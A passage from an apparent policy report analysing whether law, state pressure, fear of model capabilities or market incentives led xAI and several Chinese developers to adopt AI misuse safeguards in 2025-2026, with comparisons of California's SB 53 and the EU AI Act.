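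| DeepSeek | Chinese pledge → same | No → yes, in summary | No → yes, by an outside tester | Filter on its own service → same, with better refusals | No → no, under adapted attacks |
| Z.ai | Both pledges → same | No → no, but co-wrote guidance | No → hacking only | Unknown → better refusals and one delayed release | Unknown → partly, against public jailbreaks |
| Moonshot | No → no | No → no | No → hacking only | Unknown → some hacking data removed | Unknown → no for K3, unknown for K3.1 Pro |
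| Alibaba | Chinese pledge → same | No → none known | Unknown → unknown | Unknown → attack data removed, CBRN training, closed flagship | Unknown → unknown |
| MiniMax | Both pledges → same | No → none known | Unknown → unknown | Unknown → unknown | Unknown → unknown |
| Mistral | Yes → yes | No → none known | No → none known | Unknown → unknown | Unknown → weak benchmark scores |

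## Did American and European law cause the changes?

Law explains much of what xAI wrote in its last two frameworks, but little else that the lagging developers did. California and the European Union adopted detailed rules for the most capable models in 2025, and xAI revised its framework shortly before each set became enforceable. By then, xAI had taken its biggest steps against biological misuse. The link between these laws and the Chinese developers' actions is much weaker.

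### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States, according to its client note *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

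California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its main duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework on ten topics, including their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, use of outside testers and security of model weights. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

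The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments for each new model by the model's release date. And it must follow its own framework, so California can now penalise a company for breaking its own commitments. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. Legislators had cut that maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

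The law defines catastrophic risk fairly narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon counts, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who gets exploits from a model and directs the attack personally therefore seems to fall outside the definition. This gap is large because testers found that several lagging developers' models rarely refused to write exploits.

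The definition is stricter than DeepSeek's policy about information available elsewhere. A developer can disregard information that people could easily get from another source, but not if that source is another AI model, even one that a competitor released carelessly.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most advanced ones. The main provision, *Article 55* (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), requires their developers to test the models (including by attacking them), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It makes no exception for models with open weights. The European Commission says the rules apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

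These duties are very general, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice that spells them out. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to assess four risks for every covered model: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they must define measurable tiers and add a safety margin. They may develop, sell or use the model only if they find the risks acceptable.

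Signatories send the Commission's AI Office their full framework and a report on each model. They also have to use independent evaluators, unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is no riskier than one already judged safe.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above the computing and revenue limits | Providers of models with systemic risk on the EU market |
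| Hacking | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | Also help that a model gives to human attackers |
| Who sees the framework | The public, with redactions that the developer must explain | The AI Office in full, and the public in summary where necessary |
| Outside testing | The developer describes its approach | Required, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
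| Required strength of safeguards | None | "Sufficiently robust" under attack |

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, so a large developer has much more reason to worry about the EU's rules than about California's.

### How closely xAI followed the legal calendar

| Date | Legal or political event | What xAI did |
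|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Deadline for the Seoul promise | Published a draft framework |
| July 2025 | The EU publishes its Code; California's bill gains a framework requirement | Released Grok 4 without a safety report |
| August 2025 | EU duties begin on the 2nd, without fines | Published its final framework and first model card on the 20th |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | |
| December 2025 | SB 53 is about to take effect | Revised the framework on the 30th |
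| June 2026 | EU fines are five weeks away | Revised the framework on the 30th |

xAI's December revision came two days before SB 53 took effect and was plainly written to comply with it. In it, xAI states that the framework complies with the Californian law and quotes the law's definition of catastrophic risk in full. xAI also changed the title from "Risk Management Framework" to "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", which is close to the law's term. Most of xAI's additions, including incident monitoring, audits and a check before wide internal use, match topics on California's list.

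SB 53 probably caused xAI's revision, which did little for misuse safeguards. xAI kept the same limits for misuse and still relied on its models' refusals to prevent hacking. That fits SB 53, which requires documents and barely covers human hackers.

The evidence for European influence on the June version is just as strong. xAI cites the Code in its footnotes and copies several passages from it almost word for word, including a list of ways to gather background information, such as web searches and "lay interviews". The revision's biggest improvement, the promise to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, also uses the Code's wording. The phrase "making available on the market" is in the Code too, and it comes from EU law, so an American company would be unlikely to choose it for itself.

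xAI also made one telling change. If the risks are unacceptable, the Code commits a signatory to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, to add safeguards, and to repeat the assessment. xAI's version of this list begins with "may" instead of "will", and it leaves out withdrawal and recall.

The Code explains why xAI's June revision added harmful manipulation as a risk and why it borrowed so much European wording. Advances in AI hacking could also have prompted the revision. Models had become much better at hacking in early 2026, which was reason enough for xAI to take the danger more seriously, but this would not explain the addition of manipulation or the European wording.

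xAI's later actions also suggest that the Code influenced it. For Grok 4.6, released in August, xAI gave outside evaluators a version without safeguards, as the Code recommends. This is weaker evidence, because outsiders had already tested Grok 4 in 2025, before either law had any force.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Mistral as a signatory of the whole Code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signing didn't lead Mistral to tell the public how it handles misuse. It still had no published framework in June 2026, though it may have given one to the AI Office privately, or it may have no model that counts as a systemic risk.

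### The August 2025 framework

xAI's final framework, released in August 2025 along with its filters against biological and chemical weapons, is harder to attribute to law. Newsom hadn't yet signed SB 53, and the EU couldn't fine anyone for another year. But xAI could have been acting in anticipation. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had just added a requirement to publish safety protocols.

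But xAI couldn't be sure that the bill would pass, since an earlier one, SB 1047, had failed. According to a summer analysis by the California State Assembly, even the size of the penalty was still unspecified. In February, months before Wiener's amendment, xAI had already promised a final framework, though no law required it to, and it kept that promise late, in August.

The Seoul promise therefore explains why xAI was writing a framework, but not why it finished in August. The European Code is one possible reason. Providers were encouraged to sign before the duties began on 2 August, so xAI had probably signed by the time it published.

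If so, xAI hadn't written its framework to match the Code. The August version omits harmful manipulation and sets no limit for hacking. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares company frameworks with the Code, notes that signatories must always consider both risks. This isn't conclusive, because xAI could have signed in July and left the work for later. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accepts that signatories might need time to carry out the Code in full.

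Public criticism best explains xAI's model card for Grok 4, which the company published the month after critics complained that the model had no safety report. SB 53 was not yet law. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the EU duties applied to new models released from 2 August, and Grok 4 was already out by then.

It is harder to say why xAI added the filters. It may have been following the leading developers or responding to Grok 4's high virology scores, and it may also have expected regulators to ask about biological misuse soon. But no government could have fined it that August for leaving the filters out, so the most important safeguard xAI added in these two years didn't depend on an enforceable law.

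### Did EU law reach the Chinese developers?

No Chinese developer appears on the Commission's list of signatories. Chinese developers would still have duties under the Act if they offered a model with systemic risk in Europe. The Act presumes such a risk above a certain amount of training computation, and DeepSeek is known for using relatively little. But the law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the Commission has broad scope to designate other models with equivalent impact or capabilities, so a model trained with less computation could still be covered.

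Whoever drafted DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 had probably read the European Code, because the two documents have many similarities. Both cover the same four risk areas, except that DeepSeek leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. Like the Code, the policy refers to "systemic risk", separates what a model can do from what it tends to do, and requires a safety margin. DeepSeek also published the policy as a summary, which is what signatories are supposed to publish under the Code.

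That doesn't mean the law compelled DeepSeek to write it. The policy contains no known reference to the AI Act, and it treats "systemic risk" as another name for "frontier risk", a term common outside Europe. It does refer to version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework. That framework matches DeepSeek's list better than the Code does, because its red lines cover the same dangers and also leave out radiological and nuclear weapons. European ideas could have reached DeepSeek through the Shanghai framework without EU law having any direct effect.

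The behavior of the other Chinese developers is further evidence against a strong European effect. If fear of fines had been the main cause, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax would probably have published frameworks too, at least if the Act covers their models, but none is known to have done so. Z.ai's staged release and Moonshot's data removal resemble safeguards that Samwald and colleagues suggest. But both companies said they took these steps because of their models' hacking ability, which would have been a problem even without the Act.

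### Neither law sets a minimum strength

Suppose Larkspur publishes a framework under which it will release any model that answers fewer than 400 of 1,000 dangerous biology questions. Its next model answers 390, and Larkspur reports this on the day of release. The limit is a terrible safeguard, but Larkspur has followed its framework and published its results, and SB 53 gives the Attorney General no power to demand a lower limit. If the model had answered 410, Larkspur could have owed up to $1 million for releasing it.

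This gives companies a reason to be vague. A numerical limit is easier to break than a promise to keep risks "acceptable", and easier to check. xAI removed its limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions in June, six months after California made such limits enforceable. No direct evidence shows that the law was the reason, but a cautious lawyer could well have recommended the removal.

The EU's rules may also have made it easier for xAI to drop the number. Signatories need measurable tiers, but they can give the details to the AI Office and publish a summary that leaves out commercially sensitive information. xAI may therefore have given the Commission precise limits that the public can't see. That would be better than having no precise limits, but outside researchers could no longer check whether Grok stays within them.

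The Code comes closer than SB 53 to requiring safeguards that work. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust" against attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer releases the model. This could be very demanding for open-weight models, because fine-tuning removes refusals so easily. A strict reading might stop a company from publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities, while a lenient one might require only a paragraph about the risk. The developer first judges whether its safeguards are robust enough, and the effect of the rule depends heavily on how often the Commission overrules that judgement.

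Like DeepSeek's tiers, the Code allows another company's release to lower a developer's requirements, but only those for preventing theft. A developer doesn't have to meet the Code's security standards for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

It is too early to judge either law by its penalties. By December 2026, the Commission had had its enforcement powers for only four months, and it must share preliminary findings with a company and hear its response before fining it. No EU fine over a misuse framework is known. California exempts reports of safety incidents from public records requests, and the state's first summary of them isn't due until 2027.

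Grok 4.5 would be a simple test of California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the day of release. xAI dated the model card six days after the launch, so it seems to have missed the deadline, unless it published the summary elsewhere or the model fell below the law's computing threshold. To bring a case, the Attorney General would only need to compare the two dates, without settling any difficult question about biology or jailbreaks.

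## What moved the Chinese developers?

The best explanation for why Z.ai and Moonshot limited hacking in August and October 2026 is that they were alarmed by what their own models could do. Pressure from the Chinese state probably contributed more than alarm did to DeepSeek's policy in December, but no Chinese rule is known to have required any of these steps. Foreign pressure mattered less, as did the wish to sell abroad, which also gave companies a reason to keep publishing weights.

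| Date | Governments | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | China publishes its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | |
| May 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to hold talks on AI | |
| 12 June | The US restricts foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | |
| 7 July | Reuters reports that China's commerce ministry has discussed export limits with developers | |
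| 16–17 July | Xi warns about loss of control | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |
| 14 August | | Z.ai holds back the weights of GLM-5.3 |
| September | China publishes Framework 3.0 | |
| 16 October | China proposes export controls on AI | |
| 24 October | | Moonshot announces K3.1 Pro, with hacking data removed |
| November | Comments on the export controls close | Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max |
| 3 December | | DeepSeek publishes its risk policy |

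### Rules about content

Chinese developers already worked under strict regulation, but it mostly concerned the content of their models' output. A company must register a generative AI service before offering it to the Chinese public. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Charles Sun, 2026) describes an application of more than 100 pages, covering the sources of the training data, emergency plans and the model's benchmark results for 31 risks. Companies had registered 748 services by the end of 2025. Companies that fail or skip registration risk fines, suspension or removal from app stores.

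The government could have used this system to demand protection against catastrophic misuse, but used it mainly to control content. The rules can't explain a change in August 2026, because they date from 2023 and so applied throughout the period when Chinese developers published almost nothing about weapons or hacking.

Chinese labs' attitudes to safety help explain why the change took so long. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an Asia Society collection on the July conference in Shanghai, reports that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. A lab with that attitude will test for political content if regulators ask about it, but won't test whether its models help with pathogens until regulators ask about that too. The finding comes from conversations around one conference, but it fits the disclosures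 that companies made under the Chinese pledge in 2025, which barely mentioned catastrophic misuse.

Several of the people Graylin spoke to blamed American chip controls for making this worse. They argued that labs short of computing power have less left over for testing and are more likely to cut corners. The shortage is real. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. But the people making this argument also want the chips, and most of what was missing in early 2025 didn't need many. The shortage might explain limited testing, but it doesn't explain the absence of risk frameworks, which a company can write without any chips. Some tests also need little computing power, as the British hacking tests of V4 Pro showed, and Moonshot had enough to produce an unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro for comparison.

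### The government's warnings

The Chinese government started to pay more attention to misuse in September 2025, when it warned in version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called this a significant development but found the remedy unsatisfying, because the government only called for better assessment of how security flaws spread from open models.

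The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator, was not rushing to issue binding rules. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that it preferred to exert influence through annual updates of its AI safety governance framework, produced with the standards body TC260. A revised Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 mentions AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that it created no new duties for developers and didn't address the use of AI for cyberattacks. In May, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, Chinese industry was still mainly concerned with chip restrictions, registration, content rules and copyright.

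Xi's speech at the Shanghai conference on 17 July made the subject more important politically. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls it Xi's first known warning specifically about loss of control of AI. Arcesati cautions that "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control and cybersecurity, and that it isn't clear Xi shares the worries of foreign safety researchers. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expected the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies could publish.

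Loss of control is a different danger from misuse, and Xi also encouraged open source in the same speech. The speech probably affected misuse safeguards mainly indirectly, by showing companies that safety now mattered to the country's leader. Concordia AI reported that the regulator then warned in September about loss of control and about AI in biology. Version 3.0 of the framework came out the same month.

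Meanwhile, by 7 July the commerce ministry had met privately with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. OODAloop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, summarising a Financial Times report, says the talks covered foreign downloads of model weights, and that foreigners could still have used the companies' services.

Fear of misuse was only one possible motive. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from an American think tank, points to growing concern about the models' hacking abilities. But a government that wanted to keep Chinese technology from foreign competitors would have raised much the same ideas, and officials also discussed making it a national security offence to leak or steal AI technology. Some lab leaders told Graylin that month that they were under no government pressure to close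 their models. Either they hadn't heard about the talks, or officials disagreed, or the plan was narrower than the reports suggested.

### What the draft export controls cover

The plan turned out to be fairly narrow. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that the draft would ban exports of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities. The commerce ministry's spokesperson gave misuse as a reason, warning that non-state groups could use malware generators against critical infrastructure, defence companies and government systems.

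The treatment of other AI technology is much more lenient:

| How a foreign user gets the technology | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| The developer publishes it as open source | Automatic licence, with almost no wait |
| The developer installs a restricted model on servers abroad | Needs a licence, which is automatic in some lower-risk cases |
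| It is already public | Outside the controls |

None of this requires a developer to build a safeguard. A foreign hacker could use a restricted model through its developer's website, and the draft wouldn't require the developer to filter the requests.

Companies had to begin registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, before the catalogue was final. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the official announcement, mainly requires the two parties' details, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) relays a state-linked account's report that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. DeepSeek published its risk policy six weeks later, and MiniMax isn't known to have one, so companies evidently didn't need a published policy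 to register.

Even so, the draft gave developers a new reason to limit their models' hacking abilities. An automatic licence is no use for a technology on the banned list, and a company that publishes a general-purpose model that is good at writing malicious code might reasonably worry that officials would put the model on that list.

### Would Beijing stop open releases?

A company that expects a government crackdown is under pressure to show restraint first. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues against expecting one, reasoning that the government could already have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so it must have considered the risks acceptable.

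Webster then considers what might change officials' minds. Use by dissidents is unlikely to, since the state watches online platforms closely and the best models need very expensive hardware. Hacking is a more plausible reason, but Chinese systems were vulnerable before these models existed, and an attacker needs expertise and computing power as well as a model. If biological misuse became the main worry, officials could require developers to filter training data or train models to refuse, without banning open releases. Chinese models also trail American ones by about six months, so officials can expect new dangers to appear in the United States first. Webster accepts that a major incident could still lead to a ban on the most advanced open releases.

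*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, argues that tiered control is coming. It cites a proposal that Chen Bing, a legal scholar at Nankai University, presented at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May. Under his proposal, developers would file basic models with the authorities. Frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment, and developers would in principle not publish technology that bears on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban the release of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in software. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the tiered approach to the public.

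Cheung and Wang don't expect the end of open weights either. They argue that open models help China make up for its lack of computing power, give Chinese chipmakers something to optimise their hardware for, and let the government and the military run AI offline on classified data.

The October draft sorts technologies into tiers, as Cheung and Wang predicted, but it makes open releases almost automatic, which is closer to Webster's view. It is much weaker than the scholars' proposals. Chen's plan would have required a security assessment before a frontier model's release, and Huang's rule would probably have kept both GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro off the internet. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column by Thorbecke, concludes that Beijing was making clear that it could shut off open models but wasn't doing so.

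### Z.ai acted before the draft

Z.ai announced its delay two months before the draft controls were published, so the published text can't have caused it. The ministry's talks could have, because Z.ai had taken part in them at least five weeks before the announcement.

Z.ai said it delayed GLM-5.3 because the model had become better at hacking than expected. That would have been an obvious reason to pause, and it seems to explain the delay better than what the ministry reportedly wanted. Officials had discussed limiting foreign downloads, but Z.ai let anyone in the world download the model after eleven days.

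Cheung and Wang's interview with a senior engineer at Z.ai also suggests that the company's thinking changed over the summer. On 17 July, the engineer told them that publishing weights made little difference to China's security, because most people lacked the computing power to run the biggest models at a threatening scale. Four weeks later, Z.ai was withholding weights. One engineer doesn't speak for the whole company, and Z.ai may have been more worried about victims outside China. Still, the new test results are the most likely reason for the change.

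The talks may have made the decision easier. Z.ai knew that the ministry was considering restrictions, and a short delay was a way to show, without giving up much, that developers could manage the risk themselves. If so, state pressure was a secondary cause, but there is no direct evidence of this.

### Moonshot acted eight days after it

Moonshot's timing looks more suspicious. Eight days after the government proposed banning exports of malware generators, the company announced that it had removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne presented the two events together.

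Eight days is too short for the draft to have caused the removal, though. Moonshot had to remove the data, train a very large model and compare it with an unfiltered version, so it must have decided well before 16 October.

Moonshot could have known about the draft before it was published. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said officials had consulted the main companies beforehand, and Reuters had reported the general plan in July. Moonshot isn't among the companies named in accounts of the July talks, but officials may have spoken to it later.

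The size of the cut is better evidence against a legal motive. The released model still solved most of Moonshot's exploit tasks, and a company trying to stay clear of a ban on malware generators would probably have removed far more. The cut fits much better with Moonshot's stated aim of not extending the frontier, because it was just large enough to put K3.1 Pro below an open-weight competitor. The British and American tests of K3 in July had also given Moonshot a recent reason to worry. The draft may have had a much smaller effect, on how prominently Moonshot publicised the removal.

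### DeepSeek and Alibaba

Capability explains less of what DeepSeek did. Its V4.1-Flash beat the released K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test, yet DeepSeek isn't known to have limited the model's hacking skills. DeepSeek's December policy also covers far more than hacking, including loss of control, the danger Xi had warned about. The policy's risk categories follow those of a state-backed laboratory.

DeepSeek also has unusually close ties to the state. Graylin reports that it is now partly state-owned, has no conventional business model and is valued partly on the expectation of government support. These ties give it reason to attend to the leadership's priorities even without an order. Charles Sun argues that Chinese technology companies often anticipate what the state wants because the state controls their access to the market and to subsidised computing power.

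This theory was meant to explain how companies build up their capabilities, but it could also apply to safeguards. Its weakness is that almost any move officials like can count as anticipation after the fact. DeepSeek also had other reasons to act. Z.ai and Moonshot had already acted, which made DeepSeek look careless, and Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, notes that Liang had publicly emphasised safety evaluation and responsible deployment. State pressure is the best single explanation for the policy, but the evidence is circumstantial.

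Alibaba's motives are even harder to determine. It had taken part in the ministry's talks, and the month after the draft it launched Qwen4-Max with attack data removed and the weights kept private. The proposed controls do not cover selling access through an API. But Alibaba also had a commercial reason to keep its best model closed, and lab leaders told Graylin that its earlier closed releases were business decisions. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute inside the company in January, when engineers wanted to publish weights in full and managers cared more about API revenue. The private weights are therefore weak evidence of safety concerns or state pressure. The removal of attack data is better evidence, though either the draft or the model's abilities could have prompted it.

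### Pressure from Washington

American threats mostly concerned issues other than misuse safeguards. The sanctions proposals that Charles Sun discusses target chip smuggling and the copying of American models by training on their answers, so a filter against bioweapons wouldn't protect a Chinese developer from either charge.

The debate changed somewhat after Kimi K3 came out in July and alarmed American officials. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposed requiring all models, including Chinese ones, to pass tests for cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss of control before entering the American market. Under such a law, better safeguards would bring in customers. Moonshot may have had this in mind when it prepared K3.1 Pro, but the proposal was only one side of an unresolved debate.

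The talks between the two governments were slow to start. After the May summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested they could begin within four to eight weeks, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue*. Yet China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) still reported an agreement to start discussions after Xi's visit to the United States in the autumn. Z.ai acted before that visit, and Moonshot and DeepSeek acted after it. No company is known to have given the talks as a reason, and the dates don't suggest a connection.

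The American example probably had more influence than the threats. Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to trusted organisations because it was good at finding vulnerabilities, and in June the US government restricted foreign access to later versions. In July RANE, a risk intelligence company, described Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as almost as good as Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. Z.ai could therefore see how Americans had treated a similar model before it decided what to do with a stronger one. Its plan resembled Anthropic's in letting vetted partners test the sensitive features first, but it ended with a public download.

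### Selling abroad

Chinese developers need foreign customers. Graylin found that text models earn little in China, so foreign demand has become the main source of growth. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in the DigiChina collection that China's leaders have more reason to show they share foreign safety concerns as Chinese models catch up with American ones, particularly in markets that matter to the competition. In August, the government released a plan to get Chinese technology companies, including AI labs, to comply with foreign laws, according to Trivium China.

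Foreign customers came to Chinese developers largely for cheap models that they could download and adapt. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, told an interviewer in 2025 that the company had to be open to enter the American market, because people there wouldn't accept a Chinese company's API. Keeping a model's weights private would therefore seriously hurt these developers' business, while delaying their release by eleven days hurts it very little.

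The wish to sell abroad therefore better explains why these measures were limited than why the developers took them. Z.ai could keep charging for its service while it tested GLM-5.3. Moonshot removed hacking data without losing much of the coding ability that customers pay for. DeepSeek kept publication relatively easy for any model that doesn't outperform competing open-weight models.

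## What does the record imply for optimism based on incentives?

The events of 2025 and 2026 give little support to the view that commercial incentives will lead AI developers to prevent catastrophic misuse. Several lagging developers did add safeguards, which a thorough pessimist wouldn't have expected. But law, the developers' alarm at their own models, and imitation of the leaders explain most of those steps better than customer demand does.

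### The case for optimism

The economics of product safety offers a good argument for optimism. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set it out while working at OpenAI, although they doubted that it would be enough for AI. It has four premises:

1. Customers can learn how safe a product is, either before they buy it or by watching what goes wrong.
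2. They prefer safer products, so they pay less for dangerous ones or avoid them.
3. A company that sells a dangerous product also damages its reputation and risks lawsuits and burdensome regulation.
4. AI developers expect to deal with customers and regulators for years, so they care about these losses.

Optimism based on incentives is the view that developers will make their systems safe because doing so is profitable. Companies also employ people who don't want to hurt anyone, which usually strengthens the case for optimism.

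Anthropic is the best example for optimism based on incentives. Kahn (2025) reports in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that Salesforce's customers in finance and health care pushed the company to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Anthropic's model was more secure. Many business customers also felt that Claude was harder to push into harmful answers, including instructions for a bioweapon. But Kahn attributes Claude's success with businesses largely to its performance on tasks such as coding. An Anthropic executive told him that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they ask, which is a kind of safety but has little to do with preventing misuse by terrorists.

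*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how the market can reward a developer for investing in safety even if nobody blames it for accidents. A developer sells access to its AI to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency suffers. Each agency's cost per unit of output is a + b/n^β, where n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the penalty for imperfect training, and β is how quickly extra data helps.

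Extra data reduces the agencies' costs, so they will pay more for access, which gives the developer a reason to invest. Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit. The developer may still invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the formula suggests why including them would change the result. If someone uses the model to attack people with no connection to the agencies, the agencies' penalty b for that danger is close to zero. More training data about refusing to help with pathogens would then benefit the agencies very little, so they wouldn't pay the developer for it.

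### Victims who aren't customers

Askell and colleagues illustrate harm to outsiders with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars over a brake problem. Bad brakes can injure pedestrians as well as the people in the car. Drivers want good brakes for their own sake, which also protects pedestrians. But someone who misuses an AI model wants its safeguards to fail, and other customers have little reason to pay for them.

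Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, has revenue of $2 billion a year and spends $1 billion running its models. A bioweapon filter accounts for $50 million of that spending, or 5%, which is about the share Amodei reports for some of Anthropic's models. The other numbers are made up. Suppose also that without the filter, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that someone uses Larkspur's model in an attack that does $1 trillion of damage, and that the filter prevents four-fifths of such attacks.

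Larkspur is worth $20 billion, so it can't lose more than that. There is also only an even chance that investigators trace the attack to its model and it loses everything as a result.

| | Without the filter | With the filter | Benefit of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack in a year | 0.1% | 0.02% | |
| Society's expected loss | $1 billion | $200 million | $800 million |
| Larkspur's own expected loss | $10 million | $2 million | $8 million |

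The filter costs $50 million and saves society $800 million a year, so it is well worth the money. But it saves Larkspur only $8 million, so if Larkspur cared only about profit, it would leave the filter out and save $42 million. Two features of the example cause this gap. A company may give too little weight to a disaster that would cost more than it could ever pay, as Askell and colleagues note, and companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are hard to trace, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

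The optimist could reply that $42 million isn't much. Larkspur could recover it by raising prices 2.1% if customers valued the filter enough to stay, but they would have to know that it worked. Larkspur could instead spend $5 million on a filter that blocks obvious requests but fails against any decent jailbreak. A bank that tested each filter with a few alarming questions before signing a contract couldn't tell them apart, so Larkspur could charge the same for either.

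Amodei calls the bioweapon filters a "classic negative externalities problem", meaning that the people harmed aren't the ones deciding whether to prevent the harm. He says that Anthropic keeps its filters because it feels this is right, even though they reduce its margins. In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2026), he said that Anthropic's safety work makes commercial pressure harder to bear. Yet he had told Kahn that safety work and business appeal had "synergies". Both statements can be true if customers pay for reliability but not for protection against catastrophic misuse. His account flatters Anthropic, but it is still some evidence that the filters reduce margins, because he would have good reason to tell investors if they paid for themselves.

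### Four explanations and their predictions

Market reward is one of four plausible explanations for what the lagging developers did, and each leads to different predictions. They may also have acted because of the law, because they were afraid of their own models, or because they could easily imitate the leaders' documents.

| Explanation | When developers act | What they guard against | How strong the safeguards are |
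|---|---|---|---|
| Market reward | When customers ask, or a safer competitor wins their business | Harms that customers suffer or notice | As strong as customers can check |
| Law | Shortly before a duty takes effect | Dangers named in the law | Enough to comply |
| Fear of the model's abilities | After an alarming test and before release | The ability that caused the alarm | Strong enough to contain it |
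| Imitation of documents | Soon after the leaders publish | The leaders' list of dangers, in similar words | Good on paper, weak in the product |

### Did customers ask for misuse safeguards?

There is little sign that customers led lagging developers to adopt safeguards. Z.ai and Moonshot said they took their measures because of their models' hacking abilities, and no lagging developer seems to have credited customers. Many foreign customers wanted weights they could download, which made strong safeguards harder to keep in place.

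Market reward does fit one pattern well. The lagging developers' models became better at refusing openly harmful requests, but most remained easy to jailbreak. A business might notice if its chatbot explained how to make a nerve agent, because a screenshot could embarrass it. It would be much less likely to notice a weakness that only a skilled attacker could find. But a developer that imitated the leaders by training its model to do well on standard refusal tests would produce the same pattern.

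An older finding also suggests that companies favour commitments they can show off. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which AI companies did best on promises about labelling content, such as watermarking, which they can demonstrate. They did worst on promises to secure model weights, and good security attracts little attention until it fails.

Mistral defends its approach by saying that businesses can add their own controls to its open-weight models. This is close to what Tsoy's model would predict, because it leaves much of the investment to customers. Relying on customers in this way works only where a business stands between the model and the person using it.

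### Why hacking came before biology

The Chinese developers' main steps in 2026 concerned hacking, and only Alibaba also announced extra training against CBRN risks. This seems to favour market reward as an explanation, because hackers attack banks and hospitals that may also be paying customers, while few people consider pandemic risk when they buy a coding assistant.

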